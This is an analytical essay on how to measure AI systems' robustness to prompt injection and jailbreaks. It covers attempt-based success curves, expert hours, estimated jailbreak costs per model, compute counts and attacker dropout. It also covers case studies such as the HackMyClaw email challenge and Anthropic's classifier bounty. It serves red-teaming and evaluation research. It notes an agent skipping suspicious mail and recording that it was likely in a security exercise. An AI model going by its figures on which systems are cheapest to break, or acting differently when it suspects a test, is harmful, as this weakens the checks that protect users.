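By July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had stopped using the ART benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses a newer indirect prompt injection benchmark instead, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan and its partners collected through another competition. The system card gives results for up to 15 attempts:

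| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The published rate is again lower than the prediction in every row, although rounding makes the comparison rough for Opus 5. These numbers can't be compared with the 4.7% for Opus 4.5, since both the scenarios and the attacks have changed. The new curve also stops at 15 attempts, which is probably far fewer than a motivated adversary would make.

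For the Shade tests, the Opus 5 card gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Together, these figures show how concentrated the successes were. The last column of the next table shows roughly how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed. All rows are for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The attacks in the browser test came from professional testers, not Shade.

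| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

In computer use, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The overall rate of 0.54% therefore doesn't describe the position of any attacker in the test, and an attacker who wanted what the weak scenario offered would have had a much better chance than that of getting it.

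Anthropic notes that its tests give attackers advantages they would usually lack in real life. Someone attacking a deployed agent usually can't practise on the exact task, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the attacker in the coding test had trained against earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5, so that row may understate what an attacker focused on Opus 5 could do.

### Who publishes a curve

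*Risk Under Pressure* says that robustness is still usually reported as a single success rate at a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic is an exception among developers, and VentureBeat presented it as the only company that publishes numbers of this kind. An Anthropic system card from November 2026, reviewed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection.

Even Anthropic publishes two or three points instead of a full curve, and it sometimes changes the measure. For Opus 4.5 it gave the success rate of a single attempt and the rate of at least one success within 200 attempts. For Opus 5 it gave the share of all 200 attempts that succeeded, which differs from the single-attempt rate if the attacker improves along the way.

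Many of the attempt-by-attempt figures for rival models also come from Anthropic's system cards, because Gray Swan tested those models for the same comparisons. In the newer benchmark, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the rivals ran on their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this probably favours the rivals. The competition that produced the attacks had included Gemini 3.1 Pro as a target, and Anthropic warns that that model's result is not directly comparable.

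A useful report would give the success rate at widely spaced numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. It would also state how many scenarios were tested, in how many the attack succeeded, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on. Reporting this takes little extra work once somebody has run the test, because a log of which attempt first succeeded in each scenario is enough to draw the whole curve.

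### Attempts before the first success

Another approach is to count how many attempts an attacker needs. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a challenge in which 839 participants made 461,640 submissions over two phases. The participants knew how the defences worked, received feedback on each submission and faced no penalty for failure. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded. The researchers considered this rate a poor measure of difficulty because teams often worked repeatedly on one level and then reused a successful attack on others. A level where teams experimented would therefore look harder than one where they arrived with a finished attack.

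They therefore measured the share of teams that solved a level and how many submissions those teams made before their first success. The table shows three defences that try to detect injections. The submission counts cover all four levels, but the share of teams is for the level that required stealing data from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

| Defence | Average submissions before first success | Standard deviation | Teams that solved the data-theft level |
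|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 60% |
| TaskTracker, which monitors a model's internal activity | 159 | 519 | 44% |
| A second language model acting as judge | 506 | 948 | 32% |

On average, teams needed nearly six times as many submissions to defeat the judge as to defeat the text classifier, but these averages don't describe a typical team. If every submission against a given defence had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average, but it is two to five times as large. Many teams must have succeeded quickly while a few needed thousands of submissions, and some of the quick teams had presumably practised on another level.

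The averages also leave out every team that gave up, which makes the defences look weaker than they were. Suppose three teams succeed after 500 submissions each and seven others give up after 1,000 each. The average among the successful teams is 500. If the hazard is constant and the same for every team, the best estimate is all 8,500 submissions divided by the three successes, or about 2,800 submissions per success. The omission matters most for the strongest defence, because more teams fail to beat it. So the judge's real advantage over the classifier may well have been more than sixfold.

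### Expert hours

Hours of expert work include the thinking between attempts, which an attempt count misses. The UK AI Security Institute found that the time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, a roughly fortyfold increase. This figure compares two particular systems on one type of request, biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended, so it doesn't show how fast safeguards are improving in general. The Institute found that basic public jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems from other developers. Even for a single model, it often took much less time to get past the safeguards on other subjects.

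The two figures also measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public technique, while the 7 hours include developing a new one. Once a new technique becomes public, the next attacker may again need only minutes, unless the developer has fixed the weakness. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

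The comparison is also imprecise. If each figure is a single observed time and the hazard is constant, two equally strong systems would produce a gap at least this large in one direction about 2% of the time, so the second system was very probably harder to break. But we know almost nothing about how much harder, because a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the average times runs from about 1 to about 1,600. Having several experts attack each system independently would narrow this interval considerably.

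### Dollars

Prices are easier for a non-specialist to interpret. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

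| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every domain tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is an estimate of how much an attacker could spend with this toolkit and still find nothing, not the price of an existing jailbreak. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and its headline figures are based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

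If an expert finds ten times as many for the same spending on prompts, each one costs a tenth as much on average. But this ignores the expert's time, and an hour of it could easily cost more than the $58. Expertise is therefore unlikely to save much money on the weakest models. It could matter much more on the strongest ones, where an expert might succeed where others find nothing, but FAR.AI's summary does not show how much difference expertise made there.

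These prices are not quite the cost to break, which covers any method of attack and includes the cost of exploiting the flaw. An attacker without the toolkit would pay more because they would first have to build something like it, while an expert with an unpublished technique might pay less. The prices also exclude the cost of exploiting the answers, for instance by carrying out the cyberattack. FAR.AI describes its figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price.

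### Computation

*Risk Under Pressure* measures effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires. One query can require far more computation than another, because some attacks test more than a hundred candidate prompts before each one they send. The count includes operations by the target model, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges success. The paper then plots the share of successful attacks against the average computation used, and reports how much computation is needed to reach a 50% success rate.

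Running a model once takes about 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *L* is the length of the text in tokens, or word fragments. Counting operations makes different kinds of attack comparable and doesn't depend on the hardware. But it makes large models look robust partly because each run takes more computation. The largest of three Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, took 20 times as much computation to break as the smallest under one type of attack. It also has about 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase would have appeared even if both models had needed the same number of queries.

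Computation is a suitable measure of effort for automated attacks on models that the attacker runs, which is what the paper studied. It tested ten open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and allowed at most ten queries per attack. When a person types attacks into a commercial chatbot, the provider does most of the computing, and the attacker's effort is mainly time and thought. The computation needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm within the same model, so an average over categories can hide one that needs much less.

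### Whether the ranking of systems holds

A test with only a few attempts may not identify the safest system, because more effort doesn't necessarily raise every system's failure rate in the same proportion, and in theory the curves can cross. Suppose that in one system 5% of scenarios always break and the others never do, while in a second system every scenario has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt. After one attempt, the second system's failure rate is 1%, compared with 5% for the first. From the sixth attempt onwards the second system's rate is higher, and by the hundredth it is 63%, while the first system's is still 5%.

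In the large competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the order of the 13 models stayed much the same as attempts accumulated. Attacks that broke the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that the models share many of the same weaknesses and that the stronger ones have fewer of them, which makes their curves less likely to cross. The researchers caution that participants spread their effort unevenly and that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

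The gaps between models did shrink when success was counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attempts on Opus 4.5 (8.5% against 0.5%). But participants broke Gemini at least once in all 37 of the scenarios that counted and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, a ratio of less than three. The second comparison would matter more to a persistent attacker with one particular goal, and Opus 4.5 has a smaller lead on it.

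When two systems are similarly robust, their ranking can reverse or disappear depending on how success is measured. In Anthropic's computer-use test without extra safeguards, single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28.4% of the time without extended thinking and 14.2% with it, but after 200 attempts both rates were 85.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that extended thinking raised the share of successful attempts from 6.21% to 7.14% but lowered the number of broken scenarios from nine to seven out of 14. With so few scenarios, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

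The type of attack can matter more than the amount of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version given extra safety training, and measured effort in trillions of operations.

| Type of attack | Qwen3-4B: cost of 50% success | Safety-trained version: cost of 50% success | Success within ten queries (original, safety-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that uses the model's internal weights | Not reached | 189 | 36%, 67% |
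| Another model rewrites the prompt | 31 | 45 | 98%, 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 21 | 25 | 86%, 83% |

The safety-trained version is more robust against the two attacks that need only ordinary access to the model, and less robust against the one that needs its weights. The extra training therefore looks worthwhile for a company that keeps its weights private, but it may have made the most technical attackers' work easier if anyone can download the model. However, templates needed the least computation to reach 50% success against both versions, so an attacker who wanted to save computation would use them, and the two versions were nearly equally robust against templates.

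## Separating boredom from better defences

A developer whose product is already in use may have no curve of success against effort, only a count of the breaks that people found each week. When the count falls, it is tempting to credit the defences. But the expected count is the product of three quantities:

breaks per week = number of probers × hours each spends × hazard per hour

Only the hazard describes the system, and even that depends on who the probers are.

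Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each spend two hours attacking a new chatbot in its launch week, and that the hazard, the rate of finding a break, is 0.001 per hour. They should find about 2 breaks. Some months later, the hazard is the same, but only 50 people a week attack the chatbot, for half an hour each. They should find 0.025 breaks a week, or one every 40 weeks. The weekly count has fallen eightyfold because there are a twentieth as many attackers, each spending a quarter as long, but judged by that count alone, the chatbot would look eighty times as robust. A motivated adversary who put in 500 hours would have about a 39% chance of success at either time.

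The novelty effect causes the opposite error. A launch can bring a rush of attacks, as Claude Fable 5's did. Suppose the chatbot's developer releases a new version that is twice as hard to break, and interest returns to its original level. The expected count rises from 0.025 to 1 a week, so the better system appears forty times worse.

Effort can also fall because the defences improved. If a developer halves the hazard and half the probers then give up because they rarely succeed, breaks fall to a quarter of their previous number. Dividing breaks by hours still gives the right hazard, but boredom didn't cause the drop in effort. Why probers left helps predict whether they will come back. Bored people may return for a new prize, while people who found the system too hard are more likely to return when somebody publishes a new technique.

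### Attackers who run out of ideas

Engineers who estimate reliability can often assume that users will keep sending the same mix of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues argued that this assumption never holds for attackers, who tend to give up a line of attack once it seems exhausted. Those inputs become rarer, while attacks that nobody imagined at the start become more likely as attackers learn. A type of attack may therefore disappear from a developer's logs because attackers believe it no longer works. If an update reopened the weakness, the number of such attacks in the logs might stay low for some time because nobody was trying them.

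Effort can fade very quickly. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They invited final-year students with a strong interest in computers to attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as normal. They planned to stop when activity died down rather than set an end date, because a deadline might have changed how the students spread their effort.

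Twenty-two students came to the briefing on 4 February 1993, but only 13 sent in a report. Over seven weeks they submitted 62 reports of attacks and breaches, almost half of them in the first days. By 5 March activity was so low that the researchers announced a closing date three weeks away, hoping to revive it.

The network was still easy to break. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to gain control of the whole system. The administrator hardly responded to the attacks, although one unrelated change made a particular method harder. Someone judging by a weekly count of reports would have thought the network was much more secure, when it was about as weak as before.

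Students stopped for opposite reasons. Some were surprised and disappointed by how easily they gained full control, and then quit. Others had few or no ideas, and some of them tried nothing. Encouraging emails helped little. Most of the students at the closing meeting said that the prize had not affected their activity and that their own interest had mattered more. But only the six most productive students came, so the researchers couldn't ask the others why they had done so little. The experiment was small, and exams in mid-March probably took up some of the students' time, though reports had become less frequent well before then.

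Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) suggest in *Security intrusion process* that the count may also fall because attackers run out of standard methods. In their three-phase model of an attack, the chance of success drops at that point, so the hazard can fall even if attackers are not bored and the defences have not improved.

To see how this affects a weekly count, suppose 100 people start together and each put in two hours a week until the test ends. The hazards below are invented, and the count includes repeated breaks by the same person.

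| Phase | Weeks | Hazard per hour | Expected breaks per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the system | 1 to 5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Using standard methods | 6 to 20 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Inventing new methods | 21 onwards | 0.002 | 0.4 |

Breaks fall by 90% in week 21, even though the same people are working the same hours on the same system. The drop is this sharp because everyone started together, as many people do after a launch. Dividing breaks by hours would not show why they fell. The developer would have to compare people at the same stage, for example by checking whether newcomers in week 21 do as well as the original group did when they started.

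### Bounty hunters who move to newer targets

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw. Much of the research on how interest in a target changes uses data from HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes for other organisations. Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and Peng Liu found that many of its public programmes received fewer reports over time. Penn State's article on the work, *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, took this to suggest that the organisations' security was continually improving. That may be partly right, since the organisations resolved most of the reported flaws, but reports would also fall if bug hunters had left.

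Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found evidence that hunters leave. They studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, where discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly as *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, discoveries in week 10 are about 40% of those in week 1, and after a year they are about 20%, so a fall of four-fifths over the first year would be fairly ordinary for a bounty programme. Some programmes behaved differently, for reasons the researchers could only guess at. Twitter's had an almost constant rate of discovery, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after its launch.

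They also calculated why hunters benefit from moving between programmes. Within a single programme, the chance that a hunter finds a *k*-th flaw falls as *k*^−1.85, while the total reward for *k* flaws grows as *k*^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as *k*^−0.45 and by the tenth flaw is about a third of its starting value. For a hunter who works across many programmes, the exponents are −1.05 and 1.24, so the expected payoff rises slowly, as *k*^0.19. The calculation leaves out the effort of searching, because the researchers had no data on hours.

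Existing programmes received fewer reports in months when a new programme opened. By the simplest estimate, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports for every new one. The effect was smaller for older programmes, perhaps because many of their hunters had already left. Maillart and colleagues had expected older programmes to lose the most.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, disagree that new programmes draw reports away from existing ones. They found no statistically significant effect in a larger HackerOne dataset, which had over 3,800 monthly observations of programmes that all started out as private. They also object that the earlier estimate may have cause and effect reversed, because companies might open programmes when they see existing ones receiving many reports.

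That objection seems to get the direction of the bias wrong. If busy months attract new programmes, new programmes will tend to coincide with high report counts, which would hide a loss of hunters rather than create the appearance of one. When Sridhar and Ng corrected for this problem and for fixed differences between programmes, they estimated a loss of about 0.15 reports per new programme. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.46 to a gain of 0.17, so their data are compatible with some movement of hunters but not with an effect as large as 1.2, at least for the programmes they studied. These included private programmes, which hunters can join only by invitation and which may keep a steadier group.

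Both studies found that older programmes receive fewer reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, a big difference given that the median programme received four. They attribute the decline to bugs becoming harder to find, but without data on hours, they can't separate this from hunters spending less time. They also had no measure of how much code each programme covered. A company that keeps adding code gives hunters new flaws to find, which may hide part of the decline. A talk summarised by IMDEA Software (2016) reported that higher rewards are associated with more reports, so higher rewards could also hide some of it.

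### Boredom among people who attack for money

Even criminals who earn an income from attacks can lose interest. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on posts from criminal forums and interviews with people who run "booter" services, which rent out attacks that knock websites offline. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious work such as keeping servers running, and the forum posts describe similar chores. Some liked having an easy income that left them free to play video games. But boredom built up over time, and one provider lost all motivation after almost a year. Another person, who had controlled a network of hijacked computers, wrote: "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it".

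In *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post about a later version of the study, the researchers reported that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime because of burnout than because of the justice system.

These people were maintaining services, which is usually less interesting than searching for weaknesses. We therefore can't infer from this research how long a motivated adversary would persist against an AI system, but it is evidence against assuming that payment prevents boredom. It also gives a reason not to rely on boredom for protection. When the person maintaining a booter service lost interest and it became unreliable, the demand for attacks remained, and customers often moved quickly to a competitor. Similarly, a criminal group or government that wants the benefits of breaking an AI system can replace a bored employee.

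All of this evidence comes from conventional computer systems, so boredom's effect on the failure rate of an AI system could be larger or smaller. Anyone can start attacking a public chatbot within seconds and without special tools, so casual interest may well rise and fall faster than it did among the students at Chalmers.

### How dropout distorts the curve

If people quit at different points, an analyst can still estimate the effort-to-break distribution *R*(*e*) from records of each person's effort. For each block of effort, the analyst calculates what share of the people still trying failed to break the system, then multiplies these shares together. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. It is reliable only if the people who quit would have done about as well as those who stayed, so recording effort does not always separate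 boredom from better defences.

This example also uses invented numbers, with 100 attackers and a system that does not change. Nobody succeeds in the first ten hours. By then, 50 people have a promising lead and a 40% chance each of succeeding in the next ten hours, while the other 50 are stuck and have a 4% chance each. If everyone continues, 22 should succeed, leaving 78% unsuccessful after 20 hours. The table shows what the analyst would estimate if 40 people quit after the first ten hours.

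| Who quits | Still trying | Expected successes | Estimated share unsuccessful after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 22 | 78% |
| 40 people at random | 60 | 13.2 | 78% |
| 40 people who are stuck | 60 | 20.4 | 66% |
| 40 people with a lead | 60 | 6 | 90% |

If the stuck people quit, the system looks weaker than it would if everyone had continued, because the estimate relies mostly on people who were doing well, whereas if the people with leads quit, it looks stronger. The students who had no ideas resemble the stuck group. Among bounty hunters, the people with leads may be more likely to quit, since the best hunters have the most attractive alternatives. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hackers submit nearly 40% of the valid reports, so losing a few of these hackers could noticeably change the estimate.

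The number of successes falls no matter who quits, so the raw count always makes the system look stronger. Keeping all 100 people in the calculation and treating those who quit as having tried for 20 hours and failed also overstates the system's strength. This would give 80% if the stuck people left and 94% if the people with leads did.

Success can also lower the average skill of the remaining attackers, if people stop once they have broken the system. Suppose that 50 skilled attackers each have a 20% chance of success every week and 50 unskilled attackers each have a 1% chance. In the first week, 10.5% of the group should succeed. By the tenth week, most of the skilled attackers have succeeded and left, and only about 3.4% of those still trying should succeed that week. Every remaining attacker has the same chance as at the start, but a developer could easily mistake the drop for a threefold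 improvement in the defences.

An analyst who knows how people were doing before they quit can correct for some of this. In the third row of the table, 10 of the 50 stuck people are still trying. If the analyst counts each of them five times, the estimate returns to 78%. This works if some stuck people stay and are otherwise similar to those who left, but the most stubborn people may differ in other ways.

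If the developer kept no record of progress, it is safer to give a range for the share of attackers still unsuccessful after 20 hours. The share is 40% if all 40 of the stuck people who left would have succeeded by then, and 80% if none would have. That range is too wide to be much use, which is a good reason to record progress from the start.

### Checking whether people are still trying

The obvious remedy is to log effort and divide breaks by hours, which gives a hazard of 0.001 in both periods of the example at the start of this section. In practice, effort is hard to log accurately. The students at Chalmers often underestimated their working time, left out time spent planning, or sent their reports late. Most of the more than 73,000 commands in the automatic log came from software running by itself, and the log missed any work on other computers. An AI company can record every prompt,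 but not the thinking attackers do between prompts.

Missing hours do little harm to a trend if the same proportion is missing throughout. However, attackers probably spend more time planning as they run out of standard methods. Suppose they find two breaks in 100 logged hours, plus 20 unlogged hours of planning. Later they find one break in 100 logged hours, plus 100 unlogged hours of planning. The hazard appears to halve if only logged hours are counted, but it falls by 70% when planning is included, so leaving out the planning makes the system look weaker than it is.

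A paid panel lets the developer fix the number of people and their hours in advance. According to Sridhar and Ng, Google does something similar by paying established hackers a retainer to take part regularly, with bonuses for results. This should reduce the drift to newer targets. But a bored panel member can work the agreed hours without trying very hard, which makes the defences look better, while a member who gets to know the system makes them look worse.

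Finding flaws and measuring a trend also call for different recruitment. Maillart and colleagues advise programmes to spend their resources on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have done well, because each person can find only a limited number of flaws in one target. This is sensible for finding flaws, but a completely new group makes it hard to tell whether a trend reflects changes in the system or in the people. One compromise is to replace a third of the panel in each round and compare each set of newcomers with earlier newcomers.

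A panel is much more informative if it also attacks an unchanged old version of the system. Suppose the panel finds 10 breaks per 1,000 hours in the old version in January. In June it finds 5 in the old version and 2 in the new one. The panel has become half as effective, so the new version is about two and a half times as hard to break, not five times as a comparison with January's result would suggest. The developer should assign the versions at random and not tell the panel which is which, although experienced members may recognise the old one. Attacks on the old version may also have become public since January, which would make it easier to break and so exaggerate the new version's improvement.

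Relaunching a bounty or contest without changing the system can show whether a quiet period was due to lack of interest. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing hunters' attention to major updates and temporarily raising rewards to bring back some of the activity of a launch. Suppose a relaunch in the opening example attracts 800 people a week for three weeks, each spending two hours. If the hazard is still 0.001, they should find about five breaks. If the defences had become ten times as strong during the quiet period, they would probably find none or one.

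The new participants may differ from the original ones, though. A larger prize could attract more skilled people, who would bring techniques that did not exist at the original launch. If relaunches become regular, hunters might also save their discoveries for the next one. A prize may also have little effect, as Olovsson and colleagues found with theirs. They worried that a much larger prize would tempt people to cheat, and thought that having a single winner might make everyone else give up once they fell behind.

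A developer can also plant a weakness of known difficulty and count how many people find it. Suppose probers find the planted weakness at a rate of 0.01 per hour, ten times the rate for real ones. The launch week, with 2,000 hours of effort, should produce 20 finds of the planted weakness and 2 real breaks. A later week, with 25 hours, should produce 0.25 finds and 0.025 real breaks. The ratio is still ten to one, which suggests that effort fell and the defences stayed the same. If the defences had become ten times as strong and people had kept trying, there would still be 20 finds a week but only 0.2 real breaks. Because people find the planted weakness more often, the developer would also notice a loss of interest sooner than from real breaks alone.

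Olovsson and colleagues decided against planting weaknesses, partly because the results might be unrealistic. Several of their students stopped after an easy success, which suggests that someone who finds a planted weakness may also be satisfied and never look for a real one. The planted weakness must also expose nothing harmful, since real attackers can find it too. Its difficulty is hard to choose, because perhaps only experts would find a difficult one, and too rarely to give a useful count, while less skilled people could keep finding an easy one long after every expert has left.

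## Interpreting a test in which nobody broke in

HackMyClaw, a public challenge that began in February 2026, is a useful example of a test in which nobody broke in, because its organiser, Fernando Irarrázaval, wrote openly about the challenge's weaknesses. He gave an AI agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, then invited readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to extract the secrets by email. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. Its only special defence was about 15 lines of instructions not to reveal the secrets or obey commands in emails.

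*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 senders sent 4,000 emails in the first three days and the secrets did not leak. By late June the total was about 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, still without a leak, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). About two-thirds of the attempts therefore came in the first three days, a clear novelty effect. The crowd did not return when sponsors and a donor added to Irarrázaval's own $100, raising the prize to $1,000 by 26 February, according to the challenge's page (HackMyClaw, 2026).

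### The rule of three

Zero breaks in 6,000 attempts doesn't mean that the chance of a break is zero. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

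| Unit | Number after three days | Upper bound | Number by June | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 4,000 | 0.075% | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Sender | 1,600 | 0.19% | 2,000 | 0.15% |

The sender is the better unit because emails from the same person are not independent. One participant sent 20 variations of an idea in four minutes. If the idea was bad, all 20 were going to fail, and we learn little more from them than from one email. If everyone sends *m* emails, and the outcomes of one person's emails have correlation ρ, then *n* emails are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With three emails per person and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 6,000 emails are equivalent to 3,000 independent ones, and the bound per email is 0.1%. At a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 2,000, the number of senders.

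Counting senders is also more useful in practice, since it estimates how likely another person from the same crowd would be to get through in about three tries. But senders are not fully independent, because people copy ideas from each other and one person can write from several addresses. Fiu also read its mail in batches, at first once an hour, so it checked its inbox at most about 72 times in the first three days. If a leak depended mostly on the agent's state at each check, there were about 72 trials, and the upper bound on the chance of a leak per check is about 4%.

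### Who the bound covers

All these bounds apply to attackers like the ones who took part, making a similar effort under the same conditions. Nobody recorded how skilled the senders were. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 were experts. For them the test is 20 failures in 20 tries, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 14%. An expert who came back for ten independent rounds of the same kind could then have up to a 78% chance of success. If none of the senders were experts, the test gives no bound for experts at all.

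The prize gave people little reason to persist. With at most a 0.15% chance of success per sender, a typical participant's chance of winning $1,000 was worth no more than $1.50. An expert who was confident of success would have valued it more, but could probably have earned more elsewhere. Most people presumably took part for fun, and Irarrázaval found that they mostly made one-shot attempts.

The attackers also had little to learn from. Failed emails got no reply, and the rules barred people from sharing techniques until the contest ended. In *HackMyClaw*, a Hacker News thread started by hentrep (2026), Irarrázaval wrote that he had once told Fiu to answer the last 50 attacks but would not do it again because of the cost. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. A motivated adversary would want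 that kind of exchange. In Anthropic's tests, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios.

The agent's behaviour also changed during the contest. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked like prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity". The skipped emails hardly tested the model's resistance, and Irarrázaval didn't say how many there were. If Fiu skipped half (again an invented figure), the bound per email doubles to 0.1%.

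A participant in the thread also pointed out that Fiu read many attacks together, so the crude ones made the subtle ones easier to recognise. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise, and said that using a new assistant for each email would have been a cleaner but more expensive test. In a normal inbox, an attack would usually arrive among invoices and newsletters, and the agent would have less reason to be suspicious. The contest therefore probably made Fiu look more robust than it would be in ordinary use.

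Other participants asked whether Fiu was still useful as an assistant. An agent that ignores all its mail will never leak a secret, and the contest didn't measure how well Fiu handled legitimate messages.

### The case for real progress

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", read the result more favourably. He was surprised that nobody succeeded, and said the result matched his impression that the AI companies' training has made these attacks much harder. He still wouldn't recommend deploying an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

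The favourable reading has considerable support. No technical barrier stopped Fiu from sending email, so only the model's own behaviour and a short set of instructions protected the secrets. If even 1 sender in 100 had been able to get through, the chance of all 2,000 failing would have been about 2 in a billion, assuming independence. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any curious programmer can extract secrets from a leading model with a few emails, at least when the model is alert to possible attacks.

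Not every model would have passed, either. Another participant in the Hacker News thread let friends chat with an OpenClaw agent that used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and reported that it gave away secrets even without an attack, because it got confused about who it was talking to. This is only an anecdote, but Irarrázaval also thought the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded, and said he would like to test weaker ones. Testing the same emails on a weaker model would have shown whether the crowd's attacks were any good.

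Much real email crime resembles the contest, since criminals send one message to huge numbers of people and never see why it failed. The per-email bound is therefore a roughly suitable measure for an owner worried about that kind of attack. An agent that receives ten such emails a year (an invented figure) would have at most about a 0.5% chance of a leak each year. However, a criminal who found one email that worked could send it to every similar agent, and the leaks would all happen together.

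### A null result followed by a break

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests the company had already run with much more effort per person. Both tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

| | Bug bounty on a prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
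| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Goal | Detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Detailed answers to eight |
| Prize | Up to $15,000 | $10,000 for the first to get all eight; $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak |
| People who got every answer with one universal jailbreak | None | One |

The second test's result is compatible with the first's. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours puts an upper bound on the rate of about one per 1,000 hours. The demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours, and at that rate a 3,000-hour test would have a 44% chance of finding none. The bounty's result did not rule out a break in the next few thousand hours, and Anthropic warned at the time that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

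Nobody cleared all eight levels of the demonstration in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second null result. Anthropic announced the cash prizes on the third day, so the participants may have succeeded because they were more motivated, because they had spent time learning the system, or both.

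The number of breaks also depends on what counts as a break. Four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the attack for some of the questions. The count could therefore be one, two or four. Anthropic paid all four people a total of $55,000. All 339 participants had passed the first question, so that figure apparently leaves out people who tried it and failed.

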